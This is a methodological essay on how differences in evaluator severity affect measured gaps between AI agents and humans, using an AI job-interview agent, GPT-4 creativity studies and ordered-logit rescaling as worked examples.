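*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes a case in which a change of evaluators hid almost all of an AI agent's improvement. The agent, Zara, conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruiting firm micro1. From March to August 2026, the firm had people watch recordings of real interviews and score them on a nine-part checklist, with parts such as latency, freezes and conversation structure. They scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about two weeks apart. The main outcome is the average of the nine parts, in standard deviations. The comparison is between the same agent at different dates, so each batch counts as a separate agent.

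One evaluator scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. A second then joined and scored roughly half of each later batch. A third scored 47 recordings in a single batch. Within the same batches, the second evaluator's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's, with a standard error of 0.05.

Differences between evaluators were large compared with the effect of anything the agent did. The batch a recording came from, which indicates when the interview took place, explained 1.4% of the variance in scores. Adding a constant for each evaluator raised this to 16.2%.

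The raw scores showed almost no trend, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. With evaluator fixed effects, the trend was 0.102 a month (standard error 0.021). The bias formula accounts for the difference. The newcomer had scored nothing on 9 May, but he scored 112 of the 260 recordings (43%) in the batch of 10 August. Multiplying 43% by −0.79 gives a bias of −0.34. Over the same period, the raw average rose by 0.34 less than the adjusted score, apart from rounding (0.13 compared with 0.48).

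In the same data, the change of evaluators hid one improvement but exaggerated another, the decline in *critical failures*, which are serious faults such as a dropped session. The newcomer was strict about the checklist but flagged fewer critical failures than his colleague did. Before adjustment for evaluator differences, critical failures appeared to decline by 1.16 percentage points a month. The adjusted decline was 0.78 points a month, which chance could explain.

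His severity also varied across the checklist. He scored 1.40 standard deviations lower on latency but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure, and the two evaluators agreed about freezes. People can see whether a video froze, but they differ on how long a pause is too long. One constant per evaluator is enough for the overall index, but comparing the parts requires a separate constant for each evaluator on each part.

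Zhang and Esposito checked the trend using only the original evaluator's scores. She rated throughout, so her scores need no adjustment for a change of evaluators. The trend in her scores was 0.124 a month, slightly steeper than the adjusted trend.

They also computed the gap between the two evaluators in each of the nine batches that both scored. If severity is constant, these gaps should differ only by chance. The newcomer was harsher in all nine, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, and a test rejected constant severity (p = 0.015). The gap widened in the middle of the period and then narrowed, so it could not have produced a steady rise over five months.

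Single batches are more exposed to errors in the adjustment. On 1 June the gap was 0.53, but the adjustment used 0.79. The newcomer scored about half of that batch, so if the 0.53 is accurate, the adjustment raised the batch's average by about 0.13 too much. Zhang and Esposito report the largest jump in the agent's performance, 0.34 standard deviations, at this batch. Some of that jump may be an artifact of the adjustment.

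The original evaluator's trend does not show how the firm divided up the recordings. If the newcomer had received the more troubled interviews, he would look harsher than he was, and his colleague's remaining recordings would have become easier after May, making both versions of the trend too steep. The scores for individual parts make this unlikely, because he did not see more freezes and critical failures, as he should have if his recordings were worse.

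No statistical adjustment could detect a change that both evaluators shared. If both became more lenient over the summer, the agent would appear to improve. The mix of candidates also changed, with software jobs rising from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May. Support tickets give some independent evidence that the agent improved. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. The absolute number of interview tickets didn't fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled. The tickets support the direction of the trend more than its size.

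They advise firms to send part of every batch to two evaluators and to have at least one evaluator rate work from every batch. With this overlap, a firm can estimate a newcomer's severity before it interprets a change in the average score. If the newcomer had replaced his colleague on 21 May without any overlap, the drop in scores would have looked exactly like one caused by a failing agent.

### When the links are weak

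A design can be connected and still say very little. Labor economists know this from studies of wages, where they try to separate what a worker would earn anywhere from what a particular employer pays. Kline (2025), in *Branching Fixed Effects*, sets out the standard model:

$$\text{log wage} = \text{worker's constant} + \text{employer's constant} + \text{noise}$$

When a worker changes firms, the worker's fixed effect cancels out of the change in pay, so the change is a noisy estimate of the difference between the two firms' effects on pay. A worker who stays at one firm provides no information about that difference. In a ratings study, evaluators correspond to workers and agents to firms, so only evaluators who score more than one agent provide this kind of comparison.

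If the 200 people who score one output each are joined by one person who scores an output from both agents, the design becomes connected and a regression with evaluator fixed effects will run. Its estimate is the gap between that person's two scores, with a standard error of 1.41. Ten such people would reduce the standard error to 0.45, and it would take 50 to match the raw gap's 0.20. If outputs were assigned to evaluators at random, the raw gap is the better estimate with fewer than 50. Otherwise, the researcher has to choose between the raw gap, which may be biased, and the fixed-effects estimate, which is unbiased but may be too imprecise to be useful.

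Real networks often depend on single links. In wage records from the Italian province of Veneto, many firms are connected to the others only by one worker's move. To get at least two independent estimates of every firm's constant, each from different workers' moves, Kline had to restrict the data to 29% of the firms in the largest connected group.

Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, work out how the shape of the network limits precision. Take one unit, such as a teacher or an evaluator, with *d* links to other units, in a network with *m* links altogether. If the noise is independent and has variance σ², the variance of the unit's estimated constant lies between two limits:

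$$\frac{\sigma^2}{d} - \frac{2\sigma^2}{m} \;\le\; \text{variance} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{d}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\lambda_2 h}\right) - \frac{2\sigma^2}{m}$$

The term σ²/*d* is what we would expect if we already knew the constants of all the neighboring units. The bracket accounts for having to estimate those constants too. Here *h* is an average of how many links the neighbors have, and λ₂ measures how hard it is to cut the network in two, with zero meaning it is already disconnected. So an evaluator who gives many scores may still have a poorly estimated constant if the people they overlap with hardly overlap with anyone else.

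Jochmans and Weidner apply this to 11,945 elementary school teachers in North Carolina. Two teachers are linked if they taught the same student, and few teachers change schools, so λ₂ is only 0.004. On average, the true variance of a teacher's constant is about 2.5 times σ²/*d*, so standard errors based on σ²/*d* are about 40% too small. People change occupations more freely, and in a network of 365 occupations λ₂ is 0.33 and the true variance is only about 3% larger than σ²/*d*.

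Imprecise estimates of evaluators' constants do not bias the estimated gap between agents, but they make evaluators seem to differ more in severity than they really do. Suppose 50 evaluators are equally severe and each gives four scores with a residual variance of 1. Their estimated constants will still have a variance of about 0.25, so they will typically appear to differ from the average by about half a point. To estimate how much real severity varies, researchers need to subtract the variance that comes from noise.

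The errors are also correlated. If an agent gets some high scores by luck, the regression overestimates the agent's quality and makes the people who scored it look harsher than they are. In wage data, this produces a spurious negative correlation between the constants of workers and firms, which Jochmans and Weidner describe as a known problem in many data sets. In ratings, it would look as if harsh evaluators had been given the better agents. To find out whether assignment was unequal, a researcher should therefore first check the record of who scored what, which contains no such error.

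An alternative is to use random effects, as *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) does with wage data. This avoids the instability that comes from single links, but it introduces some bias by pulling every estimated constant toward the overall average.

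## How did estimated gaps between humans and AI change when evaluator effects were added?

In two studies that report estimates with and without evaluator fixed effects, adding the effects made most gaps between humans and AI somewhat larger and changed few conclusions. Both studies used GPT-4, and one also used the image generator DALL-E 2, so their findings about AI's creative ability are out of date. Their paired estimates are still useful because they show how fixed effects change the results from real scores.

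### Humans against two versions of GPT-4

*Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* (Maltese, Pelletier and Guichardaz, 2024) compared people with GPT-4 on three tasks. The first was to write a story, based on personal memories, that used ten words about castles. The second was to list unusual uses for five everyday objects, such as a brick and a T-shirt. The third was to draw an animal from a planet very different from Earth. GPT-4 worked with DALL-E 2 on the drawing.

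The study's three agents were humans, a plain AI and an "expert" AI. The plain AI received the same instructions as the humans. For the expert version, GPT-4 first wrote itself a prompt meant to make it more creative. In the text task, this prompt described a medieval storyteller whose unlikely hero uses the listed objects to overcome challenges.

The 199 evaluators came mostly from the University of Strasbourg's student pool. Each worked on one task and scored 15 texts, 15 drawings or nine lists of uses, selected at random, without knowing that an AI had made some of them. Nearly every output had three or four evaluators. They scored outputs from 0 to 5 on up to four of five criteria: validity (following the instructions), form (style and quality), elaboration (detail), originality and, for uses only, feasibility.

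Since the scores are ranked categories, Maltese and colleagues used an *ordered logit*. This regression assumes that a continuous hidden score lies behind each score, and that thresholds cut it into the categories from 0 to 5. The hidden score is

$$Y^*_{ij} = \beta_H\,\text{Human}_j + \beta_E\,\text{Expert}_j + \gamma\,\text{Length}_j + \alpha_i + \text{noise}$$

The plain AI is the reference, so β_H is the gap between humans and the plain AI, and β_E is the gap between the two versions of the AI. For texts, the length control is the number of words; for uses, it is the average number of words per idea; and for drawings, it is the share of the image that is drawn on. The evaluator's constant α appears only in the second version of each regression.

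A coefficient of −0.495 for humans means that the odds of a human text scoring above any given threshold are $e^{-0.495}$, or 0.61, times the odds for a plain AI text of the same length. In the tables below, standard errors are in parentheses, and an asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level.

For the texts, the estimates were:

| Criterion | Human, no constants | Human, with constants | Expert AI, no constants | Expert AI, with constants |
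|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | −0.495* (0.207) | −0.370 (0.230) | −0.237 (0.182) | −0.606* (0.207) |
| Form | −0.762* (0.200) | −0.766* (0.214) | −0.561* (0.173) | −0.776* (0.187) |
| Elaboration | −0.594* (0.201) | −0.613* (0.218) | −0.533* (0.175) | −0.653* (0.191) |
| Originality | 0.177 (0.198) | 0.281 (0.206) | −0.270 (0.170) | −0.368* (0.177) |

For the unusual uses:

| Criterion | Human, no constants | Human, with constants | Expert AI, no constants | Expert AI, with constants |
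|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | −0.734* (0.209) | −1.330* (0.263) | 0.079 (0.220) | −0.026 (0.265) |
| Feasibility | −1.185* (0.246) | −1.538* (0.278) | −0.234 (0.262) | −0.302 (0.282) |
| Originality | −1.078* (0.209) | −1.394* (0.230) | 0.584* (0.222) | 0.817* (0.241) |

For the drawings:

| Criterion | Human, no constants | Human, with constants | Expert AI, no constants | Expert AI, with constants |
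|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.086 (0.167) | 0.105 (0.174) | 1.283* (0.147) | 1.535* (0.156) |
| Form | −1.307* (0.174) | −1.530* (0.181) | 1.117* (0.145) | 1.225* (0.149) |
| Elaboration | −1.101* (0.171) | −1.194* (0.176) | 1.206* (0.143) | 1.389* (0.148) |
| Originality | 0.200 (0.167) | 0.232 (0.170) | 1.605* (0.148) | 1.786* (0.153) |

Adding evaluator effects changed the conclusion in 3 of the 22 comparisons, all about texts. Two concern validity. The third concerns the expert AI's originality, where the estimate moved from just short of significance to just past it. One coefficient, for the expert AI's validity on the uses task, changed sign, but it can't be distinguished from zero either with or without evaluator effects.

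Twenty of the 22 coefficients moved further from zero, and all 22 standard errors rose. Coefficients in an ordered logit tend to grow in magnitude when added constants explain part of the scores, even if the earlier estimates had no bias.

For the drawings, all eight coefficients grew by 8% to 22% when evaluator effects were added. Each agent's drawings received 325 scores from the 65 evaluators, an average of five per evaluator. If every evaluator did score five drawings by each agent, severity would affect all the agents' averages equally, as in a fully crossed design, and the growth would not be due to harsh evaluators scoring more of one agent's work.

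### The case that reversed

Without evaluator fixed effects, humans followed the text instructions significantly less well than the plain AI, and the expert AI did about as well as the plain AI. When the fixed effects were added, humans no longer differed significantly from the plain AI, but the expert AI did significantly worse. Maltese and colleagues base their conclusions on the estimates with fixed effects, ranking the plain AI and humans equal on validity and the expert AI below both.

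They suggest that the expert prompt made GPT-4 stick to the list of castle words, which led to repetitive stories about knights and princesses. At least for validity, this part of their argument depends on the evaluator effects, because the expert AI's coefficient was not significant without them.

The evidence for humans is weaker than the change in significance suggests. The human coefficient moved by 0.125, about half its standard error, and an estimate can cross the significance threshold without changing much. The regression also compares both humans and the expert AI only with the plain AI, so it doesn't directly test whether humans did better than the expert AI.

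The two coefficients also moved in opposite directions. A general stretching of the scale would have moved both away from zero, so something else must have changed too, and the length control accounts for most of it.

Adding the evaluator constants raised the estimated effect of each extra word on validity from 0.001 to 0.003. Human texts were about 153 words shorter than plain AI texts, and expert AI texts were about 107 words longer. The increase of 0.002 per word therefore raises the human coefficient by about 0.31 and lowers the expert AI coefficient by about 0.21, even if the scores stay the same.

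To get the gap between the texts that people and the AI actually wrote, we have to add the effect of length back in:

$$\text{total human gap} = \beta_H - 153\,\gamma$$

Without evaluator constants, this gives a total gap of −0.495 − 0.153, or about −0.65. With them, it gives −0.370 − 0.459, or about −0.83. The total human disadvantage grew, although the part that remains at equal length shrank from 0.495 to 0.370. For the expert AI, the same calculation gives a total gap of about −0.13 without the constants and about −0.29 with them.

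The word coefficients are rounded to three decimal places, so a published 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015. Over 153 words, that range makes a difference of 0.15. The total human gap was therefore between −0.57 and −0.73 without the constants and between −0.75 and −0.91 with them. These ranges don't overlap, so rounding alone can't explain why the gap grew.

The other criteria follow the same pattern:

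| Criterion | Effect per word, no constants | Effect per word, with constants | Total human gap, no constants | Total human gap, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.001 | 0.003 | −0.65 | −0.83 |
| Form | 0.004 | 0.006 | −1.38 | −1.69 |
| Elaboration | 0.009 | 0.012 | −1.97 | −2.45 |
| Originality | 0.006 | 0.008 | −0.74 | −0.95 |

The total human gap grew by roughly a quarter on every criterion, allowing for rounding, when evaluator effects were added. This uniform growth looks as if the whole scale stretched. If the evaluator effects had corrected a bias specific to validity, we would expect the change in the validity gap to stand out from the others.

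It is less clear why the word coefficient for validity tripled. Evaluators who were strict about instructions may by chance have received more of the long texts, which would have hidden part of the effect of length until the constants adjusted for their strictness. The change could also be partly noise, since the coefficient's standard error is about 0.001.

The estimated human disadvantage on validity is −0.83 for the texts as written and −0.37 for a hypothetical case in which people and the AI wrote texts of equal length. The data provide little direct evidence about the equal-length case because few human texts were as long as a typical AI text. Human texts averaged 227 words (SD 89), plain AI texts 380 (SD 46), and expert AI texts 487 (SD 51). The equal-length estimate therefore relies heavily on the assumption that every extra word adds the same amount to the hidden score.

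The unadjusted averages are consistent with the larger number. On the scale from 0 to 5, validity averaged 4.42 for the plain AI, 4.32 for the expert AI and 4.08 for humans. The claim that humans matched the plain AI on validity therefore holds only with both the length control and the evaluator constants. Maltese and colleagues note how much the length control matters. When they removed it, the expert AI beat both other agents on elaboration and originality.

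### What the better fit shows

Maltese and colleagues also report the Akaike information criterion (AIC) for each regression. It measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for every number the model has to estimate:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here *k* is the number of estimated parameters and *L* is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed scores. A lower AIC is better. Adding constants always improves the fit at least a little, so AIC penalizes each parameter to prevent a model from getting a better AIC just because it has more of them.

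For the validity of texts, adding the evaluator constants lowered the AIC from 2,257.55 to 1,970.32, a drop of 287. One of the 70 evaluators serves as the reference, so the model needs 69 extra constants, which add 138 to the penalty. This means 2 ln *L* must have risen by about 425. If all the evaluators had been equally severe, we would expect a rise of only about 69, so differences in severity explain the result far better than chance does.

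The AIC fell for all eleven outcomes:

| Task | Validity | Form | Elaboration | Feasibility | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 287 | 299 | 271 | | 178 |
| Uses | 311 | | | 54 | 112 |
| Drawings | 160 | 96 | 75 | | 64 |

For texts and drawings, the drop in AIC was smallest for originality. In the Dutch schoolchildren's data, by contrast, the two evaluators differed in severity more on originality than on completeness or practicality. A drop in AIC doesn't directly measure how many points evaluators differ by, and two evaluators are too few to establish a general pattern. Still, evaluators may not always differ most in severity on originality. They can also differ a lot in how strictly they apply instructions, especially loose ones such as "draw an alien animal".

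The validity of uses had both the largest drop, 311, and the largest growth in a significant coefficient, with the human gap going from −0.734 to −1.330.

A lower AIC after adding evaluator effects shows that evaluators differ in severity, but it doesn't show that the estimated gap between agents was biased. For the drawings, the AIC fell by between 64 and 160, and none of the conclusions changed.

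The study also shows why researchers might prefer constants to a list of evaluators' characteristics. In separate regressions, Maltese and colleagues used 13 traits and answers from their questionnaire, including age, gender, native language and use of AI. For the validity of texts, the trait regression had a worse AIC, at 2,221 compared with 1,970 for the version with a constant per evaluator. The trait regression left out the agents, so the comparison isn't exact, but that omission can't explain a difference of about 250 points. Most of the differences in severity came from something the questionnaire didn't measure.

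Some evaluator traits did matter. For example, native French speakers gave lower scores for form, as one might expect, since they notice awkward French more easily. Maltese and colleagues conclude that evaluators' profiles did not influence the scores, which seems too strong given estimates like this one. A safer conclusion is that they found no consistent pattern across the tasks.

### Writers with and without AI ideas

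The second study, *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2023), compared people who wrote stories alone with people who could get story ideas from GPT-4. No AI wrote a story on its own, so the "agents" here are three groups of human writers.

They recruited 293 writers in the United Kingdom and asked each for an eight-sentence story about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned each writer a topic and one of three groups. In the first group, 95 people wrote without AI. In the second, 100 people could ask AI for one three-sentence idea, and in the third, 98 could ask for up to five. About 88% of those who could ask for an idea did so.

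Another 600 people then scored the stories from 1 to 9. Each read six stories, two on each topic, without knowing that some writers had been offered help. Doshi and Hauser excluded some writers, which left 3,519 evaluations, or about 12 per story. The novelty index averages ratings of how novel, original and rare the story is. The usefulness index averages ratings of whether the story suits its audience, could be developed into a book, and would be likely to become one.

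Doshi and Hauser used an ordinary linear regression, so the coefficients are in points on the nine-point scale. Here the comparison is with people who wrote without AI, and every estimate is significant at the 5% level:

| Outcome and help available | No constants | With constants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, one idea | 0.207 (0.089) | 0.204 (0.079) | −0.003 |
| Novelty, up to five ideas | 0.311 (0.087) | 0.355 (0.078) | +0.044 |
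| Usefulness, one idea | 0.185 (0.090) | 0.246 (0.084) | +0.061 |
| Usefulness, up to five ideas | 0.453 (0.090) | 0.538 (0.084) | +0.085 |

Adding evaluator effects left the conclusions unchanged and strengthened the evidence. For writers with one idea, the usefulness estimate went from about 2.1 times its standard error to 2.9 times. For writers with up to five ideas, the gain in usefulness rose from 9.0% of the unaided writers' average to about 10.7%.

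In a linear regression the scale stays fixed, so these changes come from which evaluators happened to score which work, not from the rescaling that affects coefficients in an ordered logit.

### Why random assignment leads to modest shifts

When each evaluator scores six random stories, about five sixths of the raw estimate comes from comparing stories scored by the same evaluator. The remaining sixth comes from comparing evaluators who happened to get many AI-assisted stories with evaluators who got few, so differences in how harshly they score can affect it. Adding a constant for each evaluator removes this second comparison.

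We can work backwards from the published numbers to see what the removed part looked like. For usefulness with up to five ideas,

$$0.453 \approx \tfrac{5}{6}(0.538) + \tfrac{1}{6}B$$

so the comparison between evaluators, *B*, was about 0.03. That is much lower than 0.538, but it is also very imprecise. The two published standard errors imply that *B* has a standard error of about 0.34, four times that of the comparison within evaluators.

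This also tells us how far the estimate should move by chance. The raw estimate differs from the one with constants by a sixth of the difference between the two comparisons:

$$\text{typical shift} \approx \tfrac{1}{6}\sqrt{0.34^2 + 0.084^2} \approx 0.06$$

Adding evaluator effects shifted the estimated gaps in usefulness by 0.061 and 0.085, and those in novelty by less. Chance seems to have given slightly more of the AI-assisted stories to harsher evaluators, and the evaluator effects corrected for this. There is no sign here that the random assignment failed.

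The effect on precision can be worked out in the same way. Constants remove the noise from severity, but they also discard the comparisons between evaluators. Write ρ for severity's share of the variance that the agents leave unexplained, and *n* for the number of outputs per evaluator. With random assignment,

$$\frac{\text{standard error with constants}}{\text{standard error without}} \approx \sqrt{(1-\rho)\,\frac{n}{n-1}}$$

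The standard error falls only if ρ is greater than 1/*n*. In the earlier example where each person scored two random outputs, severity made up half the variance, so ρ equaled 1/*n* and the standard error stayed at 0.20. If each person scores six stories, the constants reduce the standard error once severity exceeds about 17% of the variance.

In Doshi and Hauser's data, the standard errors fell by about 10% for novelty and 7% for usefulness. This implies that evaluator severity accounted for roughly a third of the variance in novelty scores and a little over a quarter for usefulness. These shares are approximate, partly because the standard errors are clustered by evaluator but not by story. They are close to the 27% that Hass and colleagues found in ratings of unusual uses for objects.

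### A larger shift from the stories' topics

Doshi and Hauser also controlled for story topic and the order in which evaluators read the stories. Controlling for order made almost no difference. Controlling for topic reduced the estimated novelty gain for writers given one AI idea from 0.203 to 0.131 (standard error 0.077), and the gain was no longer significant at the 5% level.

The topics therefore changed this estimate far more than the evaluator constants did. The study assigned both topics and evaluators at random, but it had 600 evaluators and only about 100 stories in each group. Uneven numbers of jungle and space stories can easily shift an average of 100 stories, and adding evaluators doesn't correct that imbalance.

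The journal version, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), reports the same main estimates and describes the results with all these controls as "qualitatively unchanged". That description is fair for the writers who could get five ideas, whose gains remained clearly positive with evaluator, order and topic effects, but too generous for the novelty gain from a single idea.

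### When the constants change nothing

By contrast, adding evaluator effects could not change the gaps in the team-creativity experiment, because its design was fully crossed. This applies to the gap between early and late access to AI and to the gap between teams with early access and teams without AI. The second gap was 0.49 points in the main analysis and 0.486 with evaluator and task effects.

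*Too Late to Prune* also reports scores from a panel of ten language models, and using this different kind of evaluator did change the result. Like the experts, the models gave higher scores to teams with access to AI than to teams without it, but their scores did not show the disadvantage of receiving that access late. Evaluator constants can't reconcile the two panels, because they adjust only for how high each evaluator scores everyone, and the panels disagreed about which teams did better.

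The comparison also depended on the scoring rule. Teams with late access submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but the experts saw no detectable gain in creativity. Adding 0.1 points to a team's score for each proposal put the late-access teams ahead.

Adding evaluator fixed effects mattered far more for the AI interviewer Zara than for the stories. Without them, Zara's improvement barely showed because a harsher evaluator had joined partway through. The story evaluators may well have differed as much in severity, but those differences fell randomly across all three groups of writers.

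Other studies average the scores before the analysis, which hides the effect of individual evaluators. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks* (Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues, 2026), 360 people wrote a short text, some with access to ChatGPT. Four randomly chosen evaluators scored each text, each evaluator scored four texts, and the regressions use each text's average score. Access to ChatGPT raised this average by 0.30 points on a ten-point scale (standard error 0.13).

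Adding evaluator effects would require the individual scores, because an average of four people's scores doesn't belong to a single evaluator. Because the assignment was random, severity doesn't bias the estimate, and evaluator effects would probably change its precision very little. If severity made up 30% of the variance, the formula above gives a standard error about 3% smaller. Real differences between the texts would make the gain smaller still, because evaluator effects don't remove that variation.

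## Why can coefficients grow even when nothing was biased?

Adding evaluator constants to an ordered logit can enlarge every coefficient, even if harsh and lenient evaluators scored each agent equally often. One reason is that the coefficients express gaps between agents relative to the unexplained noise in the scores, and the constants reduce that noise. The other is that estimating a constant for each evaluator tends to exaggerate the gaps when each evaluator gives only a few scores. Both effects probably contributed to the larger coefficients in the creativity study by Maltese and colleagues, where 20 of 22 moved further from zero.

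### A hidden score cut into categories

The ordered logit turns each hidden score Y* into a category by comparing it with the thresholds τ:

$$Y_{ij} = k \ \text{ if } \ \tau_{k-1} < Y^*_{ij} \le \tau_k$$

The thresholds τ don't have to be evenly spaced. An evaluator may move easily from a 3 to a 4 but save the 5 for exceptional work, and the model then puts a wide gap between the last two thresholds.

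*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) explains the thresholds with an example in which 10% of scores are 1 and another 15% are 2. The first threshold must be the point with 10% of the hidden scores below it, and the second the point with 25% below it. The ordered logit uses the logistic curve, which looks like a normal curve with slightly heavier tails. If the baseline hidden scores are centered on zero, the thresholds are ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20 and ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10. If another agent's hidden scores are one unit higher, its share of 1s falls to 3.9% and its combined share of 1s and 2s to 10.9%. One coefficient accounts for the shift in every category. In practice, the software estimates the thresholds and coefficients together.

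We can learn only the order of the hidden values from the scores, so the hidden scale has no natural unit. If we doubled every hidden value, threshold and coefficient, the model would predict the same scores. Logit software therefore sets the unit by convention, fixing the variance of the noise at π²/3, or about 3.29. A coefficient of 1 means a gap of one unit on a scale where the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.81.

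### Why the unit changes

In a linear regression, adding a control that explains part of the scores lowers the residual variance, and the coefficients can stay the same. In an ordered logit, the residual variance can't fall because the software always sets it at 3.29, so the coefficients and thresholds have to grow instead.

In a simple case, there are two rating categories, "good" and "not good". A lenient and a harsh evaluator each judge many outputs, half from agent A and half from agent B. The lenient evaluator's constant is 2, the harsh one's is −2, and the true coefficient for B is 1.

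| Evaluator | A judged good | B judged good | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 88% | 95% | 7 | 1.00 |
| Harsh | 12% | 27% | 15 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 50% | 61% | 11 | 0.45 |

Both evaluators have a gap of 1 in log-odds between the two agents, but a regression without evaluator constants gives a coefficient of 0.45. Adding the constants raises the coefficient to 1, although neither evaluator scored more of one agent's work. The 0.45 is the difference in the log-odds of a good verdict when we don't know who the evaluator is, and the 1 is the difference within one evaluator's judgments.

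Statisticians call this *non-collapsibility*. It is separate from bias, and *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for General Responses* (2021) demonstrates it in a randomized experiment with no confounding. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) explains that differences in probability, unlike odds ratios, are collapsible, which is why the combined gap of 11 percentage points is the average of 7 and 15. The same paper notes that adjusting a logit makes the estimated odds ratio less precise, which helps explain why all 22 standard errors rose in the creativity study. Larger standard errors don't mean weaker evidence here. The estimate for the originality of the expert AI's drawings went from 10.8 to 11.7 times its standard error.

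For evaluators whose constants follow a normal distribution, there is a useful approximation, which *Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (2023) gives as

$$\beta_{\text{without constants}} \approx \frac{\beta_{\text{with constants}}}{\sqrt{1 + 0.346\,\sigma^2_\alpha}}$$

Here σ²_α is the variance of the evaluator constants on the hidden scale, and 0.346 is the square of 16√3/(15π). If the variance is 2, adding the constants multiplies the coefficients by √1.692, or about 1.30.

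| Variance of evaluator constants | Share of hidden-score variance | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 1.08 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 38% | 1.30 |
| 4 | 55% | 1.54 |

The middle column shows the intraclass correlation on the log-odds scale, which is the evaluator variance divided by the sum of that variance and 3.29. The two evaluators in the earlier example had a variance of 4, but the coefficient grew by more than a factor of 1.54 because they were at two extremes rather than normally distributed.

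The approximation was close in one comparison using simulated ordinal data from *Modelling correlated ordinal data by random-effects logistic regression models* (2016). Adding a random effect changed two thresholds from −1.83 and −0.77 to −2.36 and −0.98. They grew in magnitude by 29% and 27%, while the formula predicts 27% from the estimated variance.

In the approximation, every coefficient grows by the same factor. This is exact if the constants follow the *bridge distribution*, a bell-shaped curve that Wang and Louis designed for this purpose in 2003. *Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024) explains that, with this distribution, averaging over the constants leaves an ordinary logit with every coefficient multiplied by the same number between 0 and 1. For other distributions, the common factor is only approximate.

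### Too few scores per evaluator

Rescaling would happen even if we knew every evaluator's severity perfectly. A second problem, the *incidental parameters problem*, arises because we have to estimate severity. In 1948, Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed that estimating a separate constant for each unit (here, each evaluator) can distort the other estimates in a model, however many units there are.

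The problem is worst when each evaluator gives only two scores. Suppose 200 people each judge one output by A and one by B. Half give both outputs the same verdict. Of the other 100, 73 rate only B's output as good and 27 rate only A's output as good.

The people who gave two identical verdicts drop out. For someone who called both outputs good, a larger constant always fits better, so the best constant is infinite and the gap between agents makes no difference to the fit. For everyone else, the best-fitting constant is −β/2, where β is the coefficient for B. This gives B a probability of being good equal to

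$$\frac{e^{\beta/2}}{1+e^{\beta/2}}$$

and gives A the same probability of being not good. The fit is best when this probability equals the observed share of 0.73. So β/2 = ln(73/27), which is about 1, and the estimate of β is 2.

The true coefficient is 1. If an evaluator calls exactly one of the two outputs good, the probability that it is B is e^β/(1 + e^β), however severe the evaluator is. Setting this to 0.73 gives β = 1. The regression with evaluator constants therefore doubles the true coefficient, and recruiting 20,000 evaluators instead of 200 would not help. The estimated constants absorb some of the noise in each person's two verdicts, which makes the verdicts look more consistent than they are. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) describes the imprecision of the constants as leaking into the coefficients of interest. This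 doesn't happen in a linear regression, because subtracting each evaluator's mean removes the constants exactly.

More scores per evaluator reduce the problem. According to *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017), the bias is on the order of the number of estimated parameters divided by the number of observations. For the creativity study, this ratio is about 8% for texts (14 scores per evaluator in the regressions), 12% for unusual uses (9 scores) and 7% for drawings (15 scores). These percentages indicate only the likely size of the bias. A score from 0 to 5 also carries more information than a yes or no, which should reduce the bias further.

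Evaluators with no finite constant can also occur in studies with more scores. The constant is plus infinity for anyone who gives every output a 5, and minus infinity for anyone who gives every output a 0. Someone could plausibly give only 5s for validity, where the plain AI's texts averaged 4.42 out of 5. Software may drop these evaluators, report an enormous constant or fail to converge. Evaluators who give almost only top scores cause a milder form of the problem. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026), a study of smoking, warns that coefficients tend to be inflated when many fitted probabilities are nearly 0 or 1.

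### Looking for a common factor

Rescaling has a recognizable pattern that we can look for in published tables. If it were the only thing happening, all the coefficients in one regression would grow by roughly the same factor. The factor could still differ between criteria, because evaluators may differ more in severity on one than on another. These are the coefficients with evaluator constants divided by those without, for the study by Maltese and colleagues:

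| Task and criterion | Expert AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Texts, validity | 2.56 | 0.75 |
| Texts, form | 1.38 | 1.01 |
| Texts, elaboration | 1.23 | 1.03 |
| Texts, originality | 1.36 | 1.59 |
| Uses, validity | changed sign | 1.81 |
| Uses, feasibility | 1.29 | 1.30 |
| Uses, originality | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| Drawings, validity | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| Drawings, form | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Drawings, elaboration | 1.15 | 1.08 |
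| Drawings, originality | 1.11 | 1.16 |

The originality of uses is the most convincing match. The coefficient on the control for words per idea grew by a factor of 1.31, close to the factors for both agents, and all three coefficients started well away from zero. A factor of 1.3 would correspond to an evaluator variance of about 2, but the true variance is probably smaller, since some of the growth must come from having only nine scores per evaluator.

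The two factors for drawing validity are even closer, partly by luck. The human coefficient was only 0.086 with a standard error of 0.167, so its growth factor could easily have been very different. For drawings in general, estimating the constants could have biased the coefficients upward by several percent, which could account for a sizable part of the growth.

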